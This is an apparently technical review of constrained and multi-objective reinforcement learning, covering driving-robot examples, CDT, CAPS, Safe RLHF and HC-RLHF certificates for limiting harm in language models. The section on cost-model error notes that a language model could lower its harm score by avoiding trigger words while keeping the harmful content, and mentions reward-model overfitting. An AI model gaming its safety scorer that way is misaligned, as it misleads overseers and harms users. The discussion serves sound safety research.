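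| Hopper | 1,100 | 220 | 1,370 | 2,420 |
| Swimmer | 16 | 6 | 39 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 650 | 150 | 1,450 | 280 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1,600 | 1,280 | 2,240 | 2,380 |

Counting the Amateur data as well, MODULI had the lower return deviation in all 12 comparisons when the data had gaps in the middle of the preference range, but in only 8 of 12 when the ends were missing. Its deviation was higher with the ends missing on every robot and at both data qualities, by a factor of 1.5 to 11. Extrapolating to more extreme users is evidently harder than filling gaps between known ones. Hypervolume barely reflects this difference. For Hopper on Expert data, it was 1.4% lower with the ends missing, while return deviation was 11 times as high.

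A good score here is not evidence of safety, and could even be a warning sign. The slider improves the scores by moving the robot away from logged behaviour, and analysts have the least evidence about costs outside the log. Without the slider, the model falls back on logged behaviour. Yuan and colleagues reasonably treat this as a defect because users don't get what they asked for, but an operator with a cost limit might prefer it because there is more evidence about its costs.

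Slopes also do not show where behaviour jumps. Suppose the driving service's log comes only from users with w below 0.4, whose cars all drive slowly. The slope in this log is zero, so the extrapolated policy still drives slowly at w = 0.9, which is safe but slower than the user wants. If the log comes only from users with w above 0.6, the same extrapolation gives fast driving at w = 0.1, so a user who asks for a gentle ride gets an incident rate of 0.30.

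### Demonstrations that contradict the request

In *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) train networks to maximise the weighted value of their actions minus a penalty of strength κ for differing from the logged actions. The penalty keeps the network away from actions whose values it cannot estimate. With several objectives, however, many logged actions come from people whose preferences differ from the current user's, and imitating what they call "preference-inconsistent demonstrations" works against that user.

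In the car example, let slow driving be 0 and fast driving be 1, and let the penalty be κ times the expected squared difference from the logged action. For a car that drives fast with probability p, the penalty is κ(0.02 + 0.96p). At w = 0.9, each additional fast trip raises the score by 0.8 and the penalty by 0.96κ, so with κ = 1 the best policy is to always drive slowly. That is also the best policy at w = 0.1, so the two users get the same policy. Lin and colleagues found something similar when they trained a four-legged robot on the whole log for two opposite preferences. The two policies earned almost the same returns, and both did worse than the policies that had produced the data.

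Reducing κ didn't help, because the value estimates then diverged in some runs. Lin and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to filter the log so that, for each requested w, only trajectories with similar preferences remain. They infer these preferences from the returns, so a trajectory that earned 800 points for speed and 200 for energy counts as having weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The second is to replace simple policy networks with more flexible ones, such as diffusion models, which can represent several conflicting styles of behaviour at once.

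Filtering solves the performance problem but removes a safeguard. In the car example, the slow trips kept the fast-driving user under the limit. Without them, only the 200 fast trips remain, the penalty favours fast driving, and the car's incident rate goes to 0.30. An operator who filters the log for training should still use all of it to estimate costs. Costs don't depend on w, so a trajectory from someone with opposite preferences is as informative about them as any other, even though it is a poor demonstration.

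The best value of κ also differs between preferences, so Lin and colleagues tune it for each requested w by running 30 trajectories in the real environment, which an operator restricted to a fixed log could not do. They argue that the risk is small because the policy has been trained for a wide range of κ and 30 trajectories are few. But no cost limit applies during these runs, and a car that drives fast on 30 trips has nine incidents on average. Their evaluation covered 101 weightings, so each run needed 3,030 extra trajectories per robot. With this tuning, and without using the recorded preferences, the diffusion version had a higher hypervolume than MORvS on four of the five Amateur tasks and two of the five Expert tasks.

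### Inferring preferences and limits from demonstrations

Largely the same team then added safety constraints in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The paper assumes that users provide a few examples of behaviour they like and consider safe, rather than stating weights or a limit. The system infers their preferences and safety requirements from these examples.

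Training produces a preference-conditioned policy that treats each cost, with its sign reversed, as another weighted objective. At deployment, the system estimates the weights that best explain the demonstrations, which by default are 128 recorded steps from two trajectories. Weights score higher if the policy would probably take the demonstrated actions under them, if the learned values fit the demonstrated rewards and transitions, and if the weights are common in the training data. The result is a normal distribution over weights, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ for each objective.

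The weight on cost plays the part of the Lagrange multiplier, so an estimate that is too low can lead to violations. Lin and colleagues therefore replace μ for each cost with the average of the upper part of its distribution:

μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α.

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and α is the fraction of the distribution that they keep. They then rescale all the weights to sum to 1. For their constrained tasks they set α = 0.7, which adds about half a standard deviation. Even if the normal distribution were exactly right, the true weight would be above this estimate 31% of the time. Setting α = 0.05 would add about two standard deviations. In either case, the distribution describes uncertainty about the weights and does not bound the policy's cost.

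The framework has no theorem about violations. Lin and colleagues cite the result that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same value, and they infer that the constrained problem is equivalent to an unconstrained one with the right weight on cost. But equal values don't imply equal policies, as the tie between slow and fast driving at λ = 2.86 showed. For a user with w = 0.9, that multiplier puts 74% of the total weight on cost. The car always drives fast if the system infers 73% and always drives slowly if it infers 75%. For a user with w = 0.6, the switch happens at 42%, so a weight set precisely for one user doesn't carry over to another.

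Two trajectories are also weak evidence of a limit, because a car with a 0.30 chance of an incident per trip completes two trips without one 49% of the time. Lin and colleagues chose demonstrations from the highest-scoring trajectories that stayed under the limit, which favours lucky trajectories when outcomes are random.

Lin and colleagues tested the framework on eight tasks from DSRL, a public benchmark for offline safe learning, with six cost limits per task. The diffusion-policy version mostly stayed within the limits and performed nearly as well as a method that was given them. The MORvS version did poorly. They also created four tasks in which a robot has two objectives and a speed limit, so that both the weights on the objectives and the limit could change. The diffusion version again had few violations. Sixteen demonstrated steps were often enough, and a more conservative α reduced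 violations further.

These four tasks come closest to a user changing preferences under a safety constraint, but they don't test unseen preferences. The training data came from policies with six weightings, from equal weights to all the weight on the first objective, and the demonstrations for each test came from one of the same six. Lin and colleagues plot the costs but don't report violation rates. A low violation count in this setting means that the system can recognise a kind of user from its training data and reproduce suitable behaviour.

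### Requesting a cost limit

Other methods keep a single reward and let the user change the cost limit. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, the constrained decision transformer (CDT). Its inputs are a sequence of past states and actions and two targets, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. A user might start with a target reward of 80 and a cost limit of 10. After each step, the system subtracts the reward earned and cost incurred from these targets, so it has to measure costs while it operates.

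The reward and cost targets can conflict. If no logged trajectory earned 80 at a cost of 10, the network could meet either target by missing the other. Liu and colleagues train it to prioritise cost. They take impossible pairs of targets, attach each pair to the highest-reward trajectory within the cost target, and add these relabelled copies to the training data. On five robot tasks with a limit of 10, CDT's average cost was below the limit on every task and 0.72 times the limit overall. Without the relabelled data, it exceeded the limit on all five. A basic version that only received the cost target as an extra input averaged 4.4 times the limit.

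Liu and colleagues averaged each result over three training runs with 20 episodes each, which is too few to estimate any one policy's cost precisely. If an episode could cost up to 100, Hoeffding's margin for 20 episodes at δ = 0.05 would be about 27, nearly three times the limit.

Liu and colleagues then varied the requested cost limit without retraining. Within the range of costs in the log, CDT's actual cost rose with the requested limit and stayed below it. For requests above the highest logged cost, it levelled off. A simpler imitation network either lost reward or, on one task, incurred much higher costs. Levelling off is the right behaviour, but limits looser than the logged costs are easier to meet, since a policy that ignores the request remains safe. A limit stricter than any logged trajectory met is harder. The training data were also unusually helpful because they covered a wide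 range of costs fairly evenly. Liu and colleagues produced them with a safe learning algorithm whose limit they raised gradually, and then thinned out crowded regions.

### When the log contains lucky trips

Bai and colleagues derive what a network like CDT would learn from unlimited data. Let F be the requested pair of reward and cost. By Bayes' rule, the network chooses action a in state s with probability

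π_F(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · Pr(F | s, a) / Pr(F | s).

It starts from the logging policy π₀ and favours the actions that were most often followed by the requested outcome. Suppose the user asks the car for a fast trip without incidents. Driving slowly never produces a fast trip, so its probability is zero and the car always drives fast. The log contains examples of the requested outcome, since about 140 of its 200 fast trips had no incident. The user asked for a cost of 0, but the expected cost is 0.30. Asking only for no incidents doesn't help much. The car drives fast on 1.4% of trips, compared with 2% in the log, and the expected cost falls only from 0.0256 to 0.024.

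The network has learned that fast trips without incidents exist, but it cannot ensure that the next fast trip will be free of incidents. Liu and colleagues restrict their analysis to logs in which a policy can reliably reproduce every trajectory, and they filter out rare trajectories that turned out well by luck. But 70% of the fast trips are not outliers, so the filter would keep them.

Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the requested and actual results, of the form

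C · ε · (1/α_F + 2) · H².

H is the number of steps, C is an unspecified constant, ε is the largest probability that a step departs from a deterministic outcome, and α_F is the smallest probability, over starting states, that the logging policy produces the requested pair. The bound grows as the requested outcome becomes rarer in the log. If the environment is deterministic, the gap is zero. With the car's numbers, ε = 0.3 and α_F = 0.014, the bound is 22C, although the cost cannot exceed 1. The bound can be even larger for a long task that is almost deterministic. With ε = 0.001, α_F = 0.05 and 200 steps, it is 880C.

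For costs, the printed inequality would also have to be reversed to certify safety. It limits how far the actual cost can fall below the request, but an operator needs to know how far the cost can rise above it. The car that incurs a cost of 0.30 after a request for 0 satisfies the inequality. Bai and colleagues describe the theorem as bounding the mismatch in general, although it bounds the mismatch on only one side.

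Bai and colleagues' own method, RCDT, adds three things to CDT. It gives more training weight to trajectories with high reward and low cost, steers the network towards actions with high estimated value, and penalises estimated cost with a coefficient that rises whenever the estimate exceeds a reference level. They report better trade-offs between reward and cost than earlier methods across several limits on DSRL. The theorem covers CDT without these additions. The reference level is set for training and may differ from the limit a user later requests, so the penalty does not enforce that limit. In a random environment, the extra weight also favours trajectories that achieved high reward and low cost by luck.

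### A violation bound for unseen limits

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does prove a bound in the useful direction. Its method, CCPO, gathers data at a few cost limits and has to behave safely at others. It learns by interacting with the environment, so an operator with only a log cannot use it as it stands.

CCPO assumes that the value of an action under a given limit is a product of two parts. One is a list of M features of the state and action, and the other is a list of coefficients that depend only on the limit. If each coefficient is roughly a polynomial of degree p in the limit, the system can estimate it from a few limits and read off the values in between. With a chosen confidence, the bound is

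cost − limit ≤ z · B(p) · σK√M / N^β(p).

N is the number of training limits, K bounds the size of the features, σ measures how far the coefficients deviate from the polynomials, and z is the normal quantile for the confidence level. B and β depend only on p. More training limits tighten the bound, but an operator cannot calculate it without knowing σ.

The bound applies only between the lowest and highest training limits, and only if those limits are evenly spaced. The car example shows why the bound cannot simply be extended beyond that range. For a user with w = 0.9, the best share of fast trips rises linearly with the limit, as (limit − 0.02)/0.28. This formula gives 136% at a limit of 0.40, and a negative share at 0.01 because no policy can meet that limit.

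Yao and colleagues trained at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at 13 limits from 10 to 70. The table shows the average excess over the limit for the ten limits not used in training. The second method adds the limit to the network's inputs. The third trains a separate policy for each training limit and combines the actions of the two policies trained at the nearest limits.

| Task | CCPO | Limit as a plain input | Combined actions |
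|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car, circling | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circling | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone, running | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant, running | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

CCPO clearly generalises better than a policy that simply takes the limit as an input. But the average combines six limits inside the training range with four outside it. An average excess of 3.25 could mean a small excess at every limit or an excess of 32.5 at a single limit. In the second case, a user who asked for a limit of 10 could get a cost of 42.5.

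When actions were combined for the running drone, its cost exceeded the limit by an average of 60, although the average limit was only 40. An action halfway between two safe manoeuvres may be unsafe. An operator who has policies that are safe at limits of 20 and 40 can instead mix whole policies, as the primal-dual loop does. An even mixture of the two has an expected cost of at most 30, without any assumption about polynomials. This method works only between limits that the operator has already certified, and it may earn less reward than a policy trained for the intermediate limit.

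### Switching between policies

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) describes CAPS, a method that trains one policy to maximise reward, another to minimise cost, and optionally some in between. CAPS also learns two functions from the log that estimate future reward and future cost. In each state, every policy proposes an action. CAPS discards the actions for which the cost so far plus the estimated future cost exceeds the limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest estimated cost. The policy networks don't use the limit, so changing it requires no retraining.

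Suppose the cost function is exact. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the expected future cost is then at most

max(lowest achievable cost, limit − cost so far) + (T − t)ε,

where T − t is the number of steps left. ε bounds how much the lowest achievable future cost can differ between the possible next states after any one action. In a deterministic environment it is zero, and the policy meets the limit whenever any policy can. With 200 steps and ε = 0.1, the theorem permits an excess of 20.

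The proof holds for any reward function and any collection of policies that includes the cost-minimising one, so it also covers users who change their weights w, although Chemingui and colleagues designed CAPS for changing cost limits. An operator could train new reward-seeking policies for each w and keep the same cost function. None of the networks that take w as an input has such a guarantee.

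CAPS's weak point is that it assumes the cost function is exact. New weights can lead the policies to propose actions that appear rarely or never in the log. If the log has no fast trips, for example, the cost function may rate fast driving as safe as slow driving, in which case CAPS allows every fast trip. In the experiments, the better version of CAPS was safe on 34 of 38 DSRL tasks and had the highest reward on 18 of those. That is a good result for the benchmark, but a failure rate of about 11% is too high for an operator who needs δ = 0.05.

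### Certifying a setting

An operator could try to certify a conditioned policy one setting at a time, using the bounds for fixed policies. Importance sampling requires the probability that the new policy takes each logged action. Lin and colleagues note in the adaptation framework that this probability is intractable for diffusion policies, so they approximate it, but the approximation would undermine the bound. MODULI generates a random plan and computes an action from it, so its action probabilities are not directly available either. CDT does output a probability distribution over actions, but its long trajectories make it subject to the curse of horizon. The networks with the best results on unseen preferences are among the hardest to certify from a log.

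That leaves trials in a simulator or under supervision, for which the existing benchmarks could be combined. The four tasks with both weights and a speed limit already record costs. Removing the extreme weights from their data, as in the Narrow data, would show how costs change for users whom the log doesn't represent. Researchers would need to report the cost separately for each weighting and each training run.

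Ordering those results by how far the policy's behaviour departs from the log is more informative than ordering them by distance from the nearest training weights, because behaviour may change sharply between close weights and stay the same between distant ones. Researchers can measure this departure by running the policy in a simulator at each setting and counting how often it visits states and takes actions that are rare in the log. If violations rise with that count, an operator would know which settings to withhold.

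## Language models trained under a harm constraint

For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the cost measures how harmful the answer is. Testing a new policy is much easier than with cars or patients, because a developer can have the new model answer thousands of prompts without showing users the answers, so harmful ones hurt nobody. The harm estimate therefore doesn't need importance ratios, and it doesn't get noisier when the new model behaves very differently from the old one.

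People are too slow and expensive to score every answer during training, so developers train a second network, the cost model, on human judgements of an earlier model's answers. The coverage problem then applies to the cost model, which may misjudge answers unlike the ones people rated. Similarly, the driving service could test fast cars on a track but still misjudge their safety if engineers had calibrated its incident detector only on slow cars.

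### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains a language model to earn a high reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split this feedback in two. Crowdworkers ranked each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness, and they labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from the harm rankings through the Bradley–Terry model, in which people judge answer y to prompt x more harmful than answer y′ with probability

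1 / (1 + e^(−(C(x, y) − C(x, y′)))).

The safe and unsafe labels add two terms to the training objective that push the cost C above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. A Lagrangian loop then maximises average reward while keeping average cost under a limit.

Dai and colleagues repeated the whole process three times. In each round they collected new answers from the current model, had people label them, and fitted new reward and cost models. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, but the method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

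### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one with the Seldonian test. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train a model to maximise reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, subject to: average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.
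3. Let the trained model answer the m prompts in the safety set, score the answers with C, and compute the upper bound C̄ + t·s/√m.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most τ, and No Solution Found otherwise.

τ is the cost limit, C̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution. The deliberately pessimistic constraint in step 2 anticipates the test. Its margin is

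K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m,

where B is the number of answers in a training batch and each t has the matching degrees of freedom. With m = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, as in the experiments, the test requires an average only 0.02 standard deviations below the limit. If B is the 128 answers that the four graphics processors handled at a time, training aims for an average about 0.5 standard deviations below it.

The theorem gives the usual Seldonian guarantee that the probability of HC-RLHF returning a model whose expected cost exceeds τ is at most δ. It assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which is much safer here than in the car example, where the importance ratios are large. Hoeffding's inequality does not need this assumption, but if scores span 40 points with a standard deviation of 5, its margin is 0.68, compared with 0.10 for the t-test.

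The printed algorithm also mistakenly compares the bound with zero instead of τ. This makes no difference when τ = 0, but the algorithm would test the wrong limit for any stricter value.

### Results on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B with HC-RLHF and compared the results with Safe RLHF. Their own cost model classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe for each model. When both methods gave safe answers, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher in 70.21% of cases for Llama3.2-3B and 92.2% for Qwen2.5-3B.

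They also asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the two methods on 100 new prompts.

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The gains in helpfulness are fairly clear, but those in harmlessness are less certain. Two equally harmless methods would produce gaps this large by chance about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen.

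To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with τ = 0 and 1,000 resampled training examples. All 30 models passed the test and were under the limit on a large held-out set. If the runs are treated as independent, the failure rate is below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just inside the promised 10%. But because no run produced an unsafe model, the experiment is better evidence for the pessimistic training than for the test's ability to reject unsafe models. In single runs on Llama3.2-3B with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

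### What the certificate covers

HC-RLHF certifies the average score that one learned cost model assigns to one trained model's answers over one distribution of prompts.

A constraint on the average cost lets very harmless answers offset harmful ones. If the cost model scores 30% of a language model's answers at +5 (harmful) and the rest at −3 (harmless), the average is −0.6 and the language model passes at τ = 0.

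The score also has no fixed zero point. HC-RLHF leaves out the two terms that set the zero point in Safe RLHF's cost model, so its own cost model learns only from differences between answers. Adding 3 to every score would not change the likelihood of any comparison, but it would raise a model's average from −1 to 2, and the model would then fail the test. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) makes this point about absolute limits in general and notes that the offset could even differ from prompt to prompt. A limit relative to the starting model's average on the same prompts would avoid the problem because the offsets cancel. However, if the starting model is harmful, such a limit would have the same weakness as safe policy improvement.

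### If users want more helpfulness

If users want more weight on helpfulness and the developer retrains with the old multiplier, it may be too low to satisfy the harm constraint, as in the car example. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed multipliers, from 0.01 to 100. With multipliers of 0.5 and below, the models became more helpful but less harmless, and with multipliers of 5 and above, they became more harmless but less helpful.

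The retrained model needs a new certificate, but the developer only has to sample answers to the safety prompts and compute the bound again. Testing many settings widens the margin only a little. For 11 settings at δ = 0.1/11 each, it rises from 0.02 to about 0.037 standard deviations. A bigger concern is that the new test relies on the old cost model, and a more helpful model may give kinds of answers that were rare in the cost model's training data.

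### If the prompts change

A model can also exceed the harm limit without retraining. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for something dangerous and the answers to them score +6 on average, while all other answers average −2, giving an overall average of −1.92. If the share of dangerous requests rises above 25%, the overall average exceeds the limit of zero, even though the model answers every prompt as before. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a stable mix of prompts, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

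Certificates for other parts of these systems have the same limitation. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies language models that judge other models' answers. The certificate can cover a distribution that includes jailbreak attempts, but it must be recomputed on a labelled sample if the prompts, the answering model or its sampling settings change. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), two methods for limiting errors on medical exam questions exceeded a 20% error limit in all ten runs when question difficulty shifted over time.

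### If answers move away from what the cost model knows

More test prompts cannot correct a biased cost model. They only make the estimate of its average score more precise. The true average harm, measured on the same scale, is at most

upper bound on the average score + average amount by which C understates harm.

HC-RLHF bounds only the first term. A developer can measure the second on the earlier model's answers by comparing the cost model's scores with human labels. If the new model gives no answer more than ρ times as often as the earlier one, the cost model's average absolute error on the new model's answers is at most ρ times its error on the earlier model's answers. This is the concentrability argument applied to the cost model. For whole answers, ρ can be very large. If an answer has 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and the new model makes each one 5% more likely, the answer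 becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

In the HC-RLHF experiments, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the cost model to a public dataset from 2023 and used it to certify versions of Qwen and Llama released in 2024, so the dataset cannot contain those models' answers.

Training can also make the cost model's errors worse, because it rewards any answer with a low cost score, including harmful answers that the model scores too low. The held-out safety set doesn't catch this, since the same cost model scores the answers in training and in the test. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the scores from Safe RLHF's cost model depend more on trigger words than on meaning. A language model could then lower its score by avoiding those words while keeping the harmful content. The paper reports about 92% agreement with human judgements for its own cost model, which is trained on harmful and harmless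 labels instead of comparisons.

Dai and colleagues refitted the cost model in every round, which keeps it closer to the current answers but doesn't remove the error. Their first cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test answers as safe or unsafe. The second and third were correct on 84.54% and 85.88%, on data that included new attacks by researchers. The third model's error rate of around 14% is large compared with the final harm rate of 2.45%, although the two figures come from different sets of answers.

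The developer can use human labels instead of the cost model for the final test. If people labelled 4,000 fresh answers and found 2.45% of them harmful, Hoeffding's upper bound at δ = 0.1 would be about 4.1%. This guarantee would apply to the rate of harm as people judge it, for the same prompts and model. Each new setting would need new labels, which cost far more than running the cost model.

### A bound that includes the cost model's error

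Latham and Moharrami do bound the error in the learned scores. Their data are a fixed set of N comparisons from two "oracles", which can be two groups of people or two criteria such as helpfulness and safety. The goal is to maximise the average reward r₁ from one oracle, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The average reward r₂ from the other oracle must stay above a minimum. A limit on harm fits this form if r₂ is the harm score with its sign reversed.

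Their coverage assumption has two parts. The reference model must give every possible answer to every prompt a positive probability, and the compared answers must differ in every direction of a known d-dimensional feature space. They also assume that both rewards are linear in those features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of r₂ is then within ε₂ of the truth for all prompts and answers at once, where ε₂ is of order

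(1/γ) · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (N·s)).

Here s measures coverage in the worst-covered direction, and γ is small if people's preferences can be very one-sided. After T steps of their algorithm, the average r₂ falls short of the minimum by at most

ε₂ + LR/(T + 1),

where R is the largest multiplier the algorithm considers and L is a smoothness constant. More computing removes the second term, but only more or better comparisons reduce ε₂. A cautious version raises the minimum by ε₂ in advance. With the same probability, it either returns a model with no shortfall or declines to return one.

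Like the confidence sets that cover every policy at once, this guarantee can hold when preferences change. Users can change r₁ as they like without affecting the error in r₂. For a particular policy, the analyst can also compute a tighter margin. This margin grows as the policy's average answer moves in directions that the comparisons cover poorly, a warning that HC-RLHF does not provide.

The bound depends on assumptions that chatbots rarely meet. It does not automatically apply to neural networks that learn their own features, and Latham and Moharrami rule out any guarantee for individual answers or for changed prompts. The constants also make the bound very loose in their experiment. The larger of the two fitted parameter vectors has a length of about 116, which makes 1/γ around 10¹⁰⁰. The main formula for ε₂ then gives its maximum value of 232, while the constraint concerned differences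 of about 0.24.

That experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons and chose between two existing answers to each prompt. It maximised safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness, so it doesn't test a limit on harm. The estimated shortfall in helpfulness dropped from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data, but it was measured with the same learned scores used in training.

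### Setting the balance while the model runs

Retraining for each user takes a lot of compute, so several recent methods let users or operators adjust the balance at inference, when the model generates its answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the multiplier, λ. LARA can work with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the system picks the one with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost. LARA finds the λ that just meets the cost limit on a small set of calibration prompts.

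For Llama3.2-3B, this value of λ was 0.6. Below it, the average cost exceeded the limit, and at λ = 0 the cost model rated the answers highly harmful. At λ = 2.0 the answers were much less helpful and only slightly safer. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models, so it seems to have rated overall quality. Anyone who monitors a harmlessness setting with a general-purpose judge could miss a real change.

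Best-of-N has two properties that help with certification. Raising λ never makes the system pick an answer with a higher cost score from the same N answers, so a certificate at λ = 0.6 also covers every higher value. The chosen answer must also come from N draws, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as before. With N = 16, the cost model's average absolute error can therefore grow at most 16-fold, whatever the user's preferences, compared with 17,000-fold in the retraining example. But doubling the weight on helpfulness has the same effect on the choice as halving λ from 0.6 to 0.3, which would put the system over the limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues also point out that LARA's calibration is sensitive to a change in prompts.

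Other methods don't behave in this orderly way. *PARM* (2025) introduces a method that steers a frozen model with a small reward model that takes the user's weights as an input. *UniARM* (2026), which presents a competing method, gives an example in which lowering PARM's weight on helpfulness from 1.0 to 0.9, a request for slightly more caution, made the answer more helpful and less harmless. This is a single example from a competing paper, but it is enough to show that an operator can't assume that every setting more cautious than a certified one is safe.

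Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights on harmlessness and helpfulness in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". When a user asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some at full weight on helpfulness, added advice about licences at equal weights, and refused at full weight on harmlessness. With this design, a change in a user's preferences changes the prompt. A test on a mixture of weights certifies only the average over users. If half the users get answers that average −8 and the other half get answers that average +4, the overall average is −2 and the system passes.

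Lee and colleagues also show that the weights used in training affect which users the model serves well. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness, but it produced almost no range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore shifts training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. When they scored the answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, while the results of an older method, Rewards-in-Context, fell sharply. Rewards-in-Context had apparently overfitted to the reward models used in its training, which is the failure that HC-RLHF's test cannot detect.

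### Beyond the weights used in training

There is little evidence on how harm changes outside the training range. *One Model for All* (2026) shows sensible answers at unseen weights such as 91% harmless and 9% helpful, but these are individual examples, and their weights lie between the extremes.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, measure how a model's harmlessness changes with a coefficient that the user sets. They train one model to be harmless and another to be harmful, subtract the harmful model's parameters from the harmless one's, and add the difference, multiplied by the coefficient, to a base model. They do the same for helpfulness. A coefficient of 1 moves the base model further than ordinary harmlessness training does, because it also moves the model away from the harmful one. For Llama3.2-3B, this extra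 step raised the harmlessness score from 1.97 to 3.59. The scores peaked at a coefficient of around 1, and negative coefficients make the model more harmful by design.

Harmlessness can also fall when the user doesn't change its coefficient. Adding vectors for honesty and emotionally supportive answers lowered the harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67. A certificate for one setting of the harmlessness coefficient therefore also depends on all the other coefficients.

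*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) pushed mixtures of model parameters further, beyond the trained range, though for programming and not for harm. It combined models that favoured correct code with models that favoured efficient code. The trade-off at first continued as expected, and then quality broke down, sooner in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 32-billion one. On one side of the trained range, the main failure was badly formatted output. If harmlessness behaves the same way, a few good results just outside the range would not show where the breakdown begins, and a limit established on a large model would not carry over to a small one.

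## Limits and checks applied at deployment

A policy can fail at settings nobody has tested, so an operator may want another safeguard after the user chooses new weights. The operator can test the new policy before deploying it, move the request to a safer setting, block some actions, limit how far the policy departs from the old one, or try the new policy on a few trips.

Suppose a user wants the car to drive fast on 90% of trips. The true cost would be 0.272, nearly three times the limit of 0.10. The table shows what this user would get under each mechanism if the log of 10,000 trips contains the expected number of incidents.

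| Mechanism | What the operator needs | What it guarantees | Fast trips for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the new policy and keep the old one if it fails | Test data | Cost within the limit, with probability 1 − δ | 2% |
| Restrict the settings to a certified region | Bounds on both incident rates | The same, for all settings in the region | 22% |
| Filter single actions | A list of unsafe states and enough records of each action | A safe way to continue after each permitted action, with probability 1 − δ | None |
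| Cap the distance from a safe policy | A safe policy and its records | Expected cost at or close to the limit | 28% |
| Try the new policy on some trips | A cost bound for the old policy, and cost measurements during use | Average cost of all trips within the limit, with probability 1 − δ | 8% at first, at most 25% |

### Testing on request and restricting the settings

The simplest check is to train a policy for the new weights, bound its cost, and keep the old policy if the bound exceeds the limit. The user gets either the whole request or none of it. With the empirical Bernstein bound, a user who asks for 18% fast trips gets them, while one who asks for 20% keeps the old policy's 2%. The old policy also needs a certificate for the current limit, because otherwise refusing a request does not guarantee the user's safety. If users make many requests, the operator has to split the allowed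 failure probability δ among the tests.

An operator can avoid refusals by certifying a region of settings in advance and moving each request to the nearest setting inside it. How much the user loses depends on how the operator defines the region. If the operator defines it by w, the car's safe region ends at 0.5, where the best policy switches to fast driving, so a user with w = 0.9 would get a car that never drives fast. If the operator defines it by the share of fast trips, exact binomial limits certify every share up to 22%, and the same user would get 22% fast trips, at a true cost of 0.082.

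### A region that grows during use

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a certified region that expands through cautious trials. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), starts with a constrained decision transformer (CDT) trained on the log. The CDT's actual reward and cost often differ from the target reward and cost it receives. PLS therefore learns by trial what reward and cost each pair of targets produces.

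PLS needs one pair of targets that the operator knows to be safe. After each trial, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a smooth function together with its uncertainty, and computes an upper bound on the cost of each safe pair. It adds another pair of targets to the region if

upper bound + L · distance ≤ limit,

where L is the most that the cost can change per unit of distance. The next trial uses the safe pair with the most uncertain cost among those that might enlarge the region. Once there is little left to learn about the region, PLS looks for the highest reward inside it.

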